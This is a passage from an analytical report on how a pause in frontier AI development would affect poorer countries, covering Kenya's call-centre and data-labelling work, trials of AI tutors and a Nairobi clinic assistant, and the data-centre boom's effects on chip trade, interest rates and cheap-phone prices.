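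Knowledge-intensive services, such as finance and IT, produced 19% of Kenya's growth between 2006 and 2019, which explains their appeal to the government, though they provided only 2% of jobs.

### What Kenya has built

Invest Kenya's *Business Process Outsourcing (BPO) investment opportunity in Kenya* (2026), a government pack for foreign investors, puts Kenya's BPO revenue at about $700 million, compared with $2.9 billion in South Africa and $37.9 billion in the Philippines. Only $267 million of Kenya's revenue comes from abroad. Kenyan firms had trouble winning foreign work long before generative AI, partly because their managers lacked experience and personal contacts with clients, and many turned to customers in East Africa instead.

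The pack forecasts that the narrower outsourcing business (call centres, back-office work and data services) will grow from $270 million in 2025 to $639 million in 2030, or to $1 billion in its optimistic case. The lower forecast assumes growth of 18.8% a year, the rate at which the wider industry grew between 2023 and 2024. But the pack's figures show outsourcing growing by only about 6% a year from 2023 to 2025. At that rate it would reach about $360 million in 2030.

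Kenya is not especially cheap, as the pack's comparison of monthly costs shows.

| | Pay of an agent serving foreign customers | Full cost of one call-centre seat |
|---|---|---|
| India | $220 | $690–940 |
| Egypt | $264 | $770–1,080 |
| Kenya | $336 | $870–1,160 |
| Philippines | $340 | $880–1,190 |
| South Africa | $489 | $1,140–1,510 |

Kenya can still win work from the United States, where a seat costs at least $4,920. But a client who cares mainly about price would choose India or Egypt, and one who wants experience can find it in the Philippines for about the same price as in Kenya.

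The government's job targets have far exceeded the industry's size. In its 2018–2022 plan, it expected outsourcing to create more than 200,000 direct jobs, according to Kenya Yearbook's *Business process outsourcing (BPO) services*. In May 2024 President William Ruto promised over a million digital jobs by 2026 (*Remarks During the Launch of CCI Global (Kenya)*). On 30 June 2026 the cabinet approved a national outsourcing policy and set up a committee on AI (Etyang 2026, *Cabinet establishes AI committee to drive artificial intelligence agenda*).

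Some official counts look much better. According to allAfrica's *Remote Work 2.0* (2026), the government says two online-work programmes created more than 300,000 digital jobs in 2025, and outsourcing created 19,650 jobs against a target of 10,000. If all 19,650 were new that year, they would make up more than half of the workforce reported in the investor pack, which is implausible when revenue was growing by 6%. The figure may cover several years or include freelancers whom the pack leaves out.

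Kenya needs more jobs than any of these targets call for. Close to a million young Kenyans finish school or college each year, and formal employers hire only about 300,000 of them, a senior labour official says in Kenya News Agency's *New policy targets 700,000 jobless youth*. An industry group formed in February 2026 hopes to help create 100,000 jobs, Ecofin Agency reports. That is fewer than the number of young people who miss out on formal work every two months.

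### Labelling data for AI companies

Kenya also supplies labour to the AI industry. Data labellers mark what is in an image, sort text into categories or judge a model's answers, and developers use the results to train and test their models. The investor pack presents this work as one of three main opportunities in Kenyan outsourcing.

Hanney and Kim write that the Kenyans who labelled hate speech, sexual abuse and violent images for OpenAI earned around $1.35 an hour. A freelancer for the labelling company Appen told Business Insider Africa that the company paid $2 an hour, or $16 a day. Over a full month of 176 hours, the first rate comes to about $240, close to the pay of call-centre agents serving Kenyan customers, and the second to about $350, close to the pay of agents serving foreign customers. But freelancers are not guaranteed a full month's work, and the ILO has warned that many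 lack social protection.

Workers have begun to organise. The Data Labelers Association is campaigning against low pay in AI training and content moderation (Koebler, *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, 2026). More than 100 former workers are seeking accountability for conditions they call exploitative (Nabiswa, *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour*). In September 2026 a French union and two Kenyan groups sent a formal notice to Teleperformance, which has 1,800 employees in Kenya, accusing its Kenyan subsidiary of disregarding workers' fundamental rights (allAfrica, *Une multinationale française mise en accusation par plusieurs associations*, 2026).

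The work can also disappear quickly. Sama, an American labelling firm with a large office in Nairobi, issued redundancy notices to 1,108 workers there after Meta ended a single contract (allAfrica, *Sama to Cut Over 1,100 Jobs in Nairobi After Meta Contract Ends*). In November 2026 Sama told creditors that it was winding down (Perrigo 2026, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*). Nine months earlier it had been a founding member of the industry group with the 100,000-job goal.

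A ban on training more capable models would itself threaten these workers' jobs, because developers would need fewer labels. Content moderation and labelling for smaller models would continue, but countries that sell labour to AI developers would still face a risk from a pause that countries selling only customer support would not.

Rethink Priorities describes data labelling as low-paid and precarious, with little chance of moving into better work. If that is right, a pause would cost Kenya wages but not much of a future industry.

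### What factory robots did to exporting countries

Studies of factory robots give the best evidence on whether automation in a rich country reduces employment in the countries that supply it. Their estimates should not be applied directly to call centres, because robots have to be bought, shipped and installed for each factory, while a language model can serve customers on several continents as soon as it is released.

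The researchers compare local areas within a country. They give each area an exposure score, roughly

$$E_a=\sum_i s_{a,i}\,R_i$$

where s is the share of workers in area a who are in industry i, and R is the number of robots that American firms added in that industry per thousand workers. Half the workers in an invented town make car parts, an industry that added 4 robots per thousand workers, and the other half process food, an industry that added none. The town's score is 2. Studies of exporting countries also weight each industry by its trade with the United States. If areas with high scores then lose more jobs than areas with low ones, robots are a likely cause.

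Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo applied this method to the United States in *Robots and Jobs* (2020). To separate the effect of robots from an industry's other troubles, they used robot adoption in Europe to predict adoption in the United States. Between 1990 and 2007, one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%.

Studies disagree about whether American robots reduced employment in Mexico. In *Does Automation in Rich Countries Hurt Developing Ones?* (2019), Erhan Artuc, Luc Christiaensen and Hernan Winkler found that one more American robot per thousand workers, about twice the actual increase from 2004 to 2014, lowered the growth of Mexican exports per worker to the United States by 6.7%. Total employment did not fall, because factory jobs disappeared in areas where the work was easy to automate but grew in others.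 In *Robots and Reshoring* (2020), Marius Faber found lower employment in the areas more exposed to American robots from 1990 to 2015.

In *U.S. Robots and Their Impacts in the Tropics* (2020), Adriana Kugler and colleagues matched Colombian social security records to data on American robot use and found that employment and earnings fell for exposed workers. But automation can also increase trade. In *Robots, Tasks and Trade*, Artuc, Paulo Bastos and Bob Rijkers found that rich countries that installed more robots bought more from poorer ones, because cheaper production let their factories expand and use more foreign materials.

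So automation abroad can hurt an exporter, though the damage was often modest and other jobs sometimes made up for it. These studies all cover workers who already had export-related jobs, so they leave out the factories that foreign firms decided not to build, which is the loss that matters most to a late entrant.

### Whether extra years would let an industry form

Suppose a foreign company is considering a 1,000-seat call centre in Nairobi. In this invented example, building the centre and training the staff costs $6 million, and the centre then makes $1.5 million a year until AI takes over the work, so the company needs four years to recover its money. If it expects the work to last three years, it won't build. If a pause extends the work to six years, it builds and has made a $3 million profit by the time the centre closes.

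A pause that adds three years of work changes the company's decision about whether to build the centre only if the work would otherwise have lasted between one and four years. If it would have lasted less than one year, the company would lose money even with the pause, and if it would have lasted more than four, the company would have built the centre anyway.

Kenya can gain even from a centre that closes. If an agent earns $336 a month and would otherwise have made $150 from informal work, 1,000 agents gain about $13 million over the six years. The company ignores that gain, so Kenya might reasonably subsidise a centre that the company would not build alone.

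The country could lose its own investment. A government that designs college courses around call-centre work, or a student who chooses one, may need longer than six years to recover the cost. A company that expected a longer pause than it got would also lose money. Any benefit that outlasts the centre depends on what managers and staff learn about foreign clients, and on whether they can use it to sell something harder to automate. Kenyan firms would have to move from simple tasks to complex projects in a few years, whereas India's firms had decades.

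Rethink Priorities is pessimistic about late entrants' prospects. It argues that AI is automating the entry-level tasks through which other countries moved into more skilled services, before most lower-income countries have had a chance to do them. It also thinks governments will find it harder to choose industries to support when technology changes unpredictably. It wants donors and governments to pay more attention to trade policy and to poorer countries' access to AI, but it doesn't propose slowing AI.

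There are two other reasons to doubt that a pause would save Kenya's plans. A training ban would not protect the simple calls and data entry that newcomers usually start with, because today's models can already do that work. Kenya's industry also had time to grow before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. It was supposed to have gained more than 200,000 jobs by the end of that year, but three years later it employed about 36,000 people.

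Kenyan officials know that AI threatens this work. Philip Thigo, the government's technology envoy, said in August 2026 that jobs would be lost and that Kenya had to prepare workers for this (allAfrica's *'Jobs Will Be Lost'* (2026)). The investor pack, on a page meant to attract companies, describes about 40% of jobs in the global industry as vulnerable to AI.

### Whether AI makes entry easier

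On a more hopeful view, AI removes some of the obstacles that kept newcomers out. According to the World Bank, Kenyan firms already use AI about as much as American ones, and South Asia's back-office exports have grown despite AI. AI assistance also helps beginners most, and most workers in a new industry are beginners. Software that suggests answers could partly make up for the lack of experience that clients found in Kenya.

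Foreign companies are still planning to expand in Kenya. CCI, which runs the country's largest call centre, has about 5,500 employees and wants more than 20,000 within a few years. Teleperformance talks of growing to 10,000 in five years. If both succeeded, they would add about 23,000 jobs to an industry of 36,000.

Shiemaa Ahmed argues in *A Key Moment for a Growing Sector* (2026) that AI changes outsourcing work more than it ends it. Her example is the payments company Klarna, which announced in early 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time staff. The next year its chief executive admitted that focusing too much on cost had lowered service quality, and the company began hiring people again. This is mixed news for Kenya. People are still needed, but for the unusual and emotional calls, which new agents have traditionally learned to handle by first answering hundreds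 of easy ones.

Translation software could open markets to Kenya where its agents don't speak the language. Morocco's call centres serve mainly French-speaking customers, while Egypt and Jordan sell services to Europe and, in Arabic, to the Gulf. With good live translation, an agent in Nairobi could answer a customer in Lyon or Riyadh, but an agent in India could do the same for $220 a month. Translation would weaken the advantage of countries that compete on language, as Morocco does in much of its business. Kenya could win some of that work, though on price alone more of it would go to India and Egypt.

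For Kenya, as for India, a restriction on release would be the greater danger if it kept new assistance and translation tools from local firms but not from their competitors. A newcomer has little of the experience and few of the existing clients that an established exporter could rely on for a while.

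## AI tutoring, clinic support and advice services

AI threatens Kenya's call centres but could also help its clinics and schools. The delayed-benefits argument depends on this help being substantial and on a slowdown postponing it. Researchers have tested AI tutors, clinic assistants and advice services in several lower-income countries. Tutoring has the best results so far, though the tools' makers took part in some of the most favourable trials.

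### Two maths tutors

Rori is a maths tutor on WhatsApp with a curriculum of more than 500 short lessons. When pupils get stuck, it offers a hint and then a worked solution. Language models let pupils type answers and questions in their own words. Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues (2024), in *Effective and Scalable Math Support*, tested Rori in 11 Ghanaian schools belonging to Rising Academies, the school network that created it. They randomly assigned five schools to use Rori for two half-hour sessions a week during study hall, while pupils in the other six had no access to it.

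All the pupils took the same 35-question test in February and August 2023. Those with Rori improved by 5.13 points and the others by 2.12. The difference is 0.36 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely pupils' scores are spread. Henkel and colleagues equate this to about an extra year of learning and put the running cost at about $5 a pupil.

In the trial, the pupils with Rori also got about an hour more maths practice a week, so some of the gain may come from the practice and not the software. About 30% of them missed the second test, compared with 20% of the other group, and the pupils who missed it had started with lower scores. If they were also slower learners, the gain looks larger than it was.

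The third weakness is the small number of schools. Henkel and colleagues used a statistical test that treats the 477 pupils as independent, but pupils in the same school share teachers and timetables. To allow for this, the margin of error should be multiplied by

$$\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where m is the number of pupils per school and ρ is the share of the variation in progress that lies between schools. With 43 pupils per school and an assumed ρ of 0.1, the margin is about 2.3 times as wide, and the result just misses the usual standard for statistical significance.

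Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a larger trial in Sierra Leone, with 1,763 pupils in 48 classes at 12 government-supported schools. Within each school and grade, researchers randomly chose half the classes to use Gemini's Guided Learning feature in half of their maths lessons for eight weeks. The feature asks pupils questions and rarely gives them the answer. Pupils worked in pairs on a shared tablet or computer. These sessions replaced ordinary lessons, so extra maths time probably doesn't explain the gain.

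Pupils in the Gemini classes gained 0.258 standard deviations more than the others, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th to the 60th percentile. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.027 to 0.488, or from almost no effect to a very large one. Pupils used Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first six weeks and then Gemini 3.0 Pro, which Google released during the trial. The programme needed a day of teacher training, a device for every two pupils and a person in each school to charge and fix the devices, so it probably cost far more per pupil than Rori.

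Pupils who were already good at maths gained most, though Google had hoped that weaker pupils would. The effect rose by 0.195 for each standard deviation a pupil started above average. If the same relationship holds for weak pupils, one who started one standard deviation below average gained only about 0.06, and one who started 1.3 below gained nothing.

### A year of schooling as a unit

Other tutoring trials have found smaller gains. The World Bank's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a review of six studies in China, Ghana, Nigeria, Türkiye and the United States, in which about 30 sessions raised learning by 0.12 standard deviations on average. The 17 estimates range from a gain of 0.55 to a loss of 0.09, and the Bank warns that published results may overstate the typical effect.

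In Türkiye, some pupils practised with an ordinary chatbot. After losing access to it, they did worse than pupils who had never had one, probably because they had used it to avoid doing the work. A version with safeguards against this reduced the harm.

The World Bank treats one standard deviation as at least 4.7 years of ordinary schooling in low- and middle-income countries, so a gain of 0.12 standard deviations equals about 0.56 of a year. At the same rate, eight weeks with Gemini in Sierra Leone equalled 1.2 years of school and Rori equalled 1.7, more than Rori's evaluators claimed. These figures are high partly because pupils in such countries learn only about 0.2 standard deviations in a typical school year. It is unclear how long the gains last, since both trials tested pupils around the end of the programme.

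### A clinic assistant in Nairobi

Penda Health runs 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship, see most patients. Its AI Consult tool reads the electronic medical record as the officer fills it in and shows a green, yellow or red signal. If the signal is red, the officer must look at the tool's advice before continuing.

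Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits to clinical officers with and without the AI tool. Independent physicians who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool. Patients reported similar results in both groups. In the AI group, 3.8% said they did not feel better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Several of the researchers work for Penda or for OpenAI, whose GPT-4o model runs the tool.

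In a later randomised trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues gave the tool to 52 of 103 clinical officers and followed 9,691 of their patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the plausible range was from 45% lower to 8% higher.

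A large effect on patients looks unlikely, but a small one is possible. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the tool prevented at most 13 treatment failures per 1,000 patients and may have caused one. Treatment seldom failed in either group, which made a small difference hard to detect. Hospital stays and deaths are rarer still, so reliable evidence on them would require studying more than 100,000 patients.

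The model cost $0.04 per patient to use, and the tool did improve the officers' notes and treatment plans. Spending on antibiotics fell by about $0.15 per patient, more than the model cost, though this comparison leaves out the cost of building the tool and keeping electronic records.

Penda may be an unusually hard place to show an improvement, because it already audits its officers and gives them feedback. Around 2019, it introduced simple computerised reminders and other quality measures, which raised compliance with national guidelines from 40% to over 90% within a year. Clinics with worse care might gain more from AI, but many would first need electronic records, which Penda has had since 2017.

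### Better notes and the same patients

A study at two outpatient clinics in Nigeria suggests why clinical notes can improve when patients' health doesn't. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), health workers received feedback from a language model. They liked the feedback and changed their prescriptions for more than half of their patients. Academic physicians who later read the notes preferred the AI-assisted plans, but physicians at the clinics saw little or no improvement in diagnosis or treatment.

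This casts some doubt on the error reductions at Penda, which also came from physicians reading records. A model can make a record more complete and more like a textbook without changing the patient's condition. It also can't detect a symptom that the health worker didn't record.

In Nigeria the assistant also led to unnecessary tests. Abaluck and colleagues found that it avoided some malaria tests that would have come back negative, but added tests for urinary infections and anaemia without detecting significantly more cases of either. The World Bank attributes this tendency to the model's bias towards practices in high-income countries, where laboratory tests are easier to get. When patients pay for tests, extra ones can use up money they need for medicine.

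Few other studies can show whether such tools help. The World Bank reports on a review that found 9,762 papers on health interventions that use AI. Only 57 tested a frontline care tool with real patients and staff in a low-resource setting, and only 17 of those measured its effect on health, quality of care or efficiency.

That is the source of the Bank's statement that just 0.2% of articles on AI in health care measure such effects. But the 17 exclude studies of hospital specialists and well-funded clinics, so the share across all of health care must be higher. The figure still shows how little evidence a health ministry in a poorer country has. The Bank concludes that language models in frontline clinics are not yet a priority, and that few AI health tools have strong enough evidence for large-scale use.

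Software that reads medical images has a better record. In Bangladesh, clinics with AI screening for diabetic eye disease saw 39.5% more patients a day. In Rwanda, patients who got an AI reading of their eye scans were 30.1% more likely to follow up on a referral than patients who waited for a person to read theirs. The World Health Organization has recommended software for reading tuberculosis X-rays since 2021. A ban on training larger chatbots would not affect these specialised tools.

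### Advice for businesses and farmers

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Nicholas Otis and colleagues, reports an experiment with 640 small-business owners in Kenya. Some got a business adviser on WhatsApp, built on OpenAI's GPT-4, and the others got a standard business guide. On average, the adviser had no effect on revenue and profit. It raised them by about 15% for owners whose businesses were already doing well and lowered them by about 8% for owners whose businesses were doing badly. Both kinds of owner asked for plenty of advice, but those with struggling businesses tended to ask about harder problems.

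In Sierra Leone too, the people who started ahead gained most. If that is the usual pattern, delaying such tools would hurt the strongest pupils and firms more than the weakest, and might even slightly benefit a struggling shopkeeper.

Farmers have gained from much simpler information. In the Indian state of Telangana, farmers who received monsoon forecasts, which the World Bank describes as AI-generated, made better decisions about what to plant and how much to invest. The benefits were more than half those of large irrigation schemes. Training an AI weather model takes a lot of computing power, but a laptop may be enough to run it, so a weather service in a poor country can use a model that someone else has trained. Google already gives 80 countries free access to its flood forecasts.

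Advice by phone can also be valuable without advanced AI. Ama Krushi, a service in the Indian state of Odisha, began in 2018, before generative AI, and now reaches more than 7 million farmers. A randomised evaluation found that it improved harvests and was worth 9 to 15 times its cost at scale. Such services can cost as little as $0.15 per farmer a year, while visits from an adviser cost $30–35.

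The World Bank expects generative AI to cut costs further, but its estimate of under $1 per conversation isn't obviously below current costs. Even at 10 cents per conversation, serving a farmer who asked one question a month would cost $1.20 a year. The extra money would buy her answers about her own field, in her own language. The evidence that such answers raise incomes is weak. Users of one AI adviser in seven African countries harvested 1.4 to 1.9 times as much as their neighbours, but they chose to sign up and may have been better farmers to begin with.

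### What a year's delay costs a million pupils

At the World Bank's rate of 4.7 years of learning per standard deviation, the average gain of 0.12 standard deviations equals 0.56 of a year's learning per pupil. If a country that could give a million pupils an AI tutor this year waits until next year, those pupils together miss 560,000 school-years. The table repeats the calculation for other gains.

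| Assumed gain from tutoring | Standard deviations | School-years lost per million pupils |
|---|---|---|
| Half the average, if results shrink at scale | 0.06 | 280,000 |
| Average of the six studies | 0.12 | 560,000 |
| Sierra Leone | 0.258 | 1,210,000 |
| Ghana | 0.36 | 1,690,000 |

If the tutor cost $5 a pupil, as Rori does, and had the average effect, the country would pay about $9 for each school-year gained. Tutoring would still be good value at half that effect, so a year's delay is a serious loss.

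### How much of the loss a slowdown would cause

A pause in training would cause little of this loss at first, because the tutors already exist. As an invented example, suppose 50,000 of the million pupils have a tutor when a one-year pause begins, and the next model would have raised the tutor's benefit by a fifth. Those pupils would lose 5,600 school-years because of the pause. The other 950,000 would lose 532,000 school-years with or without the pause, because they have no tutor.

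A long pause would do much more harm. If half the pupils had a tutor after ten years, and better models would by then have doubled its benefit, those pupils would be losing 280,000 school-years a year because of the pause. That equals the loss among the other half from not having today's tutor.

The loss would also be larger if new models brought tutors to pupils who can't use them now. Suppose the next model could talk to children in their home language, and this let another 50,000 of them use a tutor. With a year's delay, those children would lose 28,000 school-years in total, five times the loss from lower quality. A law that withdrew existing models would cause an equal loss for the 50,000 pupils who already had a tutor.

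So the harm from a pause depends on whether better models would have made the tools more effective or more widely used. The trials give some evidence on this.

| Tool | Model it used | What limited the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Rori, Ghana | Specialised language models, 2023 | Phones and supervised study time |
| Gemini tutor, Sierra Leone | Gemini 2.5 Pro, then 3.0 Pro | Devices, and pupils who started behind |
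| AI Consult, Kenya | GPT-4o | Officers often didn't follow the advice |
| Business adviser, Kenya | GPT-4 | Weaker owners asked about harder problems |

AI tutors have not produced clearly larger gains with newer models. The gain was 0.36 in Ghana in 2023 and 0.26 in Sierra Leone in late 2025, with much stronger models. The trials differ too much to prove that model quality is irrelevant, but if the gain depended mainly on the model, it should have grown.

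The clinics provide more direct evidence. Physicians reviewed 1,000 of AI Consult's red alerts and judged the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 918. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases and partly in 573, and the reviewers considered the officers' decisions unjustified in 716. A perfect model could have improved the advice in at most 82 cases, while officers could have followed it more fully in 805. A better model might also catch mistakes that never triggered an alert, which this review didn't measure.

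Penda spent much of its effort on getting officers to use the tool. The first version, from February 2024, required officers to click a button to get advice. They did so in about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. In January 2025 Penda introduced a version that runs automatically, and its staff then had to adjust the alerts so that officers didn't learn to dismiss them. Korom and colleagues describe this gap between what models can do and what clinics do with them as the main bottleneck. The tool's effect on errors grew after Penda began coaching officers to use it.

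Penda also chose GPT-4o partly for its speed. Models that reason for longer handle difficult cases better, but an answer is of little use if it arrives after the officer has explained the treatment to the patient. However, AI research also produces faster models, so a pause could delay one that is both quick and better at difficult cases.

Working conditions can also limit a tool, as the World Bank argues about AI in general. In a Rwandan study that tested whether a model could decide on referrals by listening to consultations, nearly a quarter of the recordings were inaudible or incomplete.

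### What later models might add

The best reason to fear a pause is that later models might do what today's can't, and language is the clearest example. More than three-quarters of the low- and lower-middle-income countries that answered a World Bank survey said AI's weakness in local languages was an important barrier to using it in public services. A tutor that spoke fluent Krio, which most Sierra Leoneans understand, might help the pupils whom the Gemini tutor left behind, some of whom struggled to read, according to their teachers.

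Google suspects that poor motivation, digital skills and reading hold back weaker pupils, and says that gains for them "will not come for free from improving AI capabilities". A model with better Krio would remove one obstacle, but pupils who are far behind in maths would still face most of the others. Developers could also keep adapting today's models to Krio during a pause.

In medicine, Agweyu and colleagues call their results a snapshot and expect newer models to reason better and make fewer unsafe suggestions. That is plausible, since GPT-4o was already well behind the best models when they published. But nobody has run a trial comparing an old model with a new one in a poorer country's clinics. Such a trial would be cheap, with software costing a few cents per patient, and it would directly measure what patients might lose from a pause.

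New drugs and vaccines could matter more than any of these tools. Neglected tropical diseases account for roughly 12% of the world's disease burden but less than 1% of research spending, according to Rethink Priorities. It thinks AI could shorten the decades it has taken to develop treatments for them, and could also help breed crops that withstand heat and drought.

Rethink Priorities gives reasons for these gains but doesn't estimate their size. It expects companies to keep using AI for profitable diseases unless governments or donors pay them to work on others, and notes that new medicines still need clinics and supply chains to reach patients. Much of the work uses specialised models, such as those that predict protein shapes, which a ban on larger general-purpose models might not affect.

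A pause would matter more if general-purpose AI became the main way to discover medicines. A country that lacks tablets can't use a better AI tutor straight away, but it may already have the nurses and refrigerators to deliver vaccines. If a pause delayed the discovery of a vaccine by a year, people there could lose nearly a year of protection.

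## The data-centre boom and what it does to poorer economies

Slowing frontier AI would probably affect poorer countries through factory orders and bond markets before it affected their clinics or call centres. The size of the effect would depend on the rule. A moratorium on data centres would directly cut orders for chips, while a ban on training larger models would cut them less, because companies would still want chips to run their existing models.

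### Exports of chips and servers

The World Trade Organization (WTO) groups chips, servers and the materials and machines used to make them as "AI-enabling goods". Their share of world trade rose from about 13% in 2023 to nearly 17% by the end of 2025, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *AI investment, Middle East conflict to shape global trade*. WTO slides published by Development Asia (2026) put trade in these goods at $4.18 trillion in 2025. In the first half of 2026, this trade was 67% larger than a year earlier and accounted for 47% of all growth in goods trade, according to Reuters' *WTO upgrades goods trade forecast as AI boom offsets Middle East disruption* (2026).

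AI does not account for all of that. *Progress and peril* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, forecasts that the five largest cloud companies will spend just over $1 trillion on AI across 2025 and 2026. That is about $500 billion a year, or an eighth of the trade. Other companies also spend on AI, and trade figures count a part each time it crosses a border, but many of these chips must end up in phones, cars and ordinary computers.

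In March the WTO put growth in this trade at 22% for 2025, but its chief economist now gives 31%, according to *WTO raises merchandise trade growth forecast to 3.9%* (Keaten, 2026). If goods making up a sixth of trade had grown by 67%, they would have accounted for about three-quarters of the 15% rise in the value of world trade, not 47%. The October figures therefore probably cover a narrower list of goods.

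Low- and middle-income countries, led by China, Mexico, Malaysia, Viet Nam and Thailand, supply about a third of the value of AI equipment exports. Of those five, the World Bank classed only Viet Nam as lower-middle-income in 2025. *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (Kurtenbach, 2026) reports that the United States and China account for more than three-quarters of net import demand for AI equipment. If those two governments agreed to a pause, factories in Penang, Malaysia, and Bac Ninh, Viet Nam, could be left without orders.

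Most poor countries are outside this trade. Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026) reports that 32 economies now produce 95% of world growth, down from 54 in April. The IMF expects energy importers with little connection to the technology boom, including many low-income countries, to fare worst.

### Where the data centres go

In 2025, data centres attracted more than a fifth of greenfield investment, which is money that foreign companies commit to new sites. Their total was more than $270 billion, and France, the United States and South Korea received 44% of it, according to figures in Real Asset Insight's *UNCTAD* (2026). One campus in France accounted for $43 billion. Brazil, Thailand, India and Malaysia were also among the top ten recipients.

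The *World Investment Report 2026*, from the UN's trade and development body, UNCTAD, covers a broader category that includes cloud services and AI software. Announced projects in this category grew from less than $50 billion in 2020 to almost $350 billion in 2025, and India received 8% of the total over those years. Low-income and lower-middle-income countries together received more than 20% of investment in other sectors but only about 10% across the sectors that UNCTAD calls strategic, so little can have gone to those other than India. UNCTAD also warns that companies delay, shrink or cancel some of the projects they announce.

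Slower AI investment would not necessarily redirect money to poorer countries. Announced projects in textiles, clothing and leather fell by about 30% in 2025, and UNCTAD links the wider fall in manufacturing projects to uncertain trade policy and companies rearranging their supply chains. Cancelling a data centre in France would not make a shirt factory in Ethiopia more profitable, except perhaps by making loans a little cheaper.

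A moratorium in one rich country might push some data centres towards poorer countries with spare land and power. But the export bar in the Sanders data-centre bill would largely prevent this.

### Minerals from the Congo

Critical minerals are the only strategic sector in which low-income countries attract a noticeable share of investment. Together with lower-middle-income countries, they received 15% of that investment between 2020 and 2025, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo was one of the main destinations.

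How much of this depends on AI is unclear. Investment in minerals grew by 17% a year, compared with 47% for AI infrastructure. UNCTAD attributes the growth to chips, AI, advanced manufacturing and clean energy together. The Congo's main minerals are copper and cobalt. Data centres need copper for wiring and cooling, but power grids and buildings use it too. Most cobalt goes into batteries, including phone batteries, so the AI boom could reduce some demand for it if it leads people to buy fewer phones.

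Mining income also does not reliably help the people who live near the mines. Rethink Priorities warns of a resource curse, in which mineral money lets rulers buy support without needing a productive population. It notes that the Congo dominates the world's cobalt supply but is still among the poorest countries. In Myanmar, unregulated rare-earth mining grew after the 2021 coup and helped finance the military regime. A slowdown would reduce such income, but also the taxes that pay for whatever public services exist.

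### Interest rates for poorer governments

When cloud companies borrow heavily to build data centres, they compete with other borrowers for the same savings, which pushes up interest rates. A poorer government that borrows in dollars pays roughly the American rate plus a premium for the risk that it won't repay. Central banks also tend to raise and cut rates together. Forbes (2026), in *Monetary Policy and Global Imbalances*, finds that interest rates in many emerging economies now closely follow the rises and falls in rich ones, but at a higher level.

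CaixaBank Research's *We need to talk about interest rates* puts average long-term rates in rich countries at about 3.7%, as high as in 2008, and lists technology companies' borrowing as one of several causes. A Reuters columnist reports that the Institute of International Finance and Barclays both expect AI to raise the neutral rate, the real interest rate that neither speeds up nor slows an economy. But the columnist also says oil-driven inflation has added to the rise in yields, and governments are borrowing more too.

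Some evidence, however, suggests that AI progress may lower interest rates. *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?*, by the large bond investor PIMCO, tracked the real interest rate that markets expect five to ten years ahead. That rate has risen by about one percentage point since January 2023. But it fell by a total of about one point on the 43 days when leading developers released important models, so it rose by about two on all other days. One possible reason for the fall on release days is that investors expect automation to leave workers with less to spend. BIS models this case and finds that the neutral rate first rises and later falls below its old level.

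So stopping new models might push interest rates up, while stopping data centres would push them down. The boom has probably also made lenders more willing to take risks. BIS says AI optimism eased financial conditions throughout 2025, which would tend to reduce the premium poorer governments pay to borrow. None of these estimates directly measures the effect on those governments. AI has probably raised their borrowing costs a little, but the evidence is too weak to support a figure.

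### The price of a cheap phone

The evidence is much firmer for phones. Phones and AI servers both need memory chips. Chipmakers have given priority to the advanced kind that AI data centres use, which earns them more, and many phone manufacturers have cut back on cheap phones as a result, according to Free Malaysia Today's *AI-driven chip shortage slowing efforts to get world online* (2026).

Memory prices in the first quarter of 2026 were more than double their level six months earlier, and they rose by another 80–90% in the second quarter, according to ITWeb's *AI boom threatens smartphone affordability* (2026). Together, these increases took prices to at least 3.6 times their earlier level. In early 2026, memory already made up more than 64% of the component cost of phones under $99, according to Mzekandaba's *Sub-$400 smartphone shipments to take a knock* (2026). At that share, an 80%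 rise in memory prices would increase the total component cost by about half unless the manufacturer used less memory. The prices of some entry-level phones rose by more than 50% within a year, according to CCS Insight's *Global Smartphone Market to Decline 15% in 2026 amid Memory Chip Crisis* (2026).

Africa's smartphone shipments were down 12% in the first quarter of 2026 (Davison, 2026, *Memory crisis weighs on Africa’s smartphone market*), and India's market for phones under $100 shrank by 59% (The Next Web, *AI is killing the cheap smartphone*). Weak consumer demand explains part of the decline, but it can't explain why memory became so expensive.

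At the end of 2025, before most of the price rise, an entry-level phone cost the poorest fifth of people in Sub-Saharan Africa 76% of a month's income. If the price rose by half and incomes stayed the same, it would cost 114%. These figures come from the GSMA, the mobile operators' association, which is also asking governments to cut taxes on cheap phones. Buyers can get second-hand phones instead, and CCS Insight expects sales of these through organised resellers to grow by 15% in 2026.

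The GSMA counts 3.4 billion people who live within reach of mobile broadband but don't use it, and its surveys in low- and middle-income countries find that the biggest barrier is the price of an internet-enabled phone. Many of the services described earlier, such as the maths tutor and the business adviser on WhatsApp, need one. The rush to build better AI is therefore probably slowing the spread of the AI that already exists. A slowdown could relieve the shortage, though chipmakers would need time to switch production back. A moratorium would help more than a training ban that left companies free to build data centres for existing models.

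### Electricity and fuel

BIS says demand for computing is already putting pressure on electricity prices, but this should mainly affect the countries that host the data centres. In host countries such as India and Malaysia, households and factories could pay more if power stations don't keep up with demand. Data centres in Virginia don't raise electricity bills in Malawi, because the two places share no grid. Poorer countries elsewhere are more likely to face longer waits for equipment. BIS lists grid equipment among the shortages caused by AI construction, and manufacturers of some gas turbines had order backlogs of three to five years even before the war in Iran.

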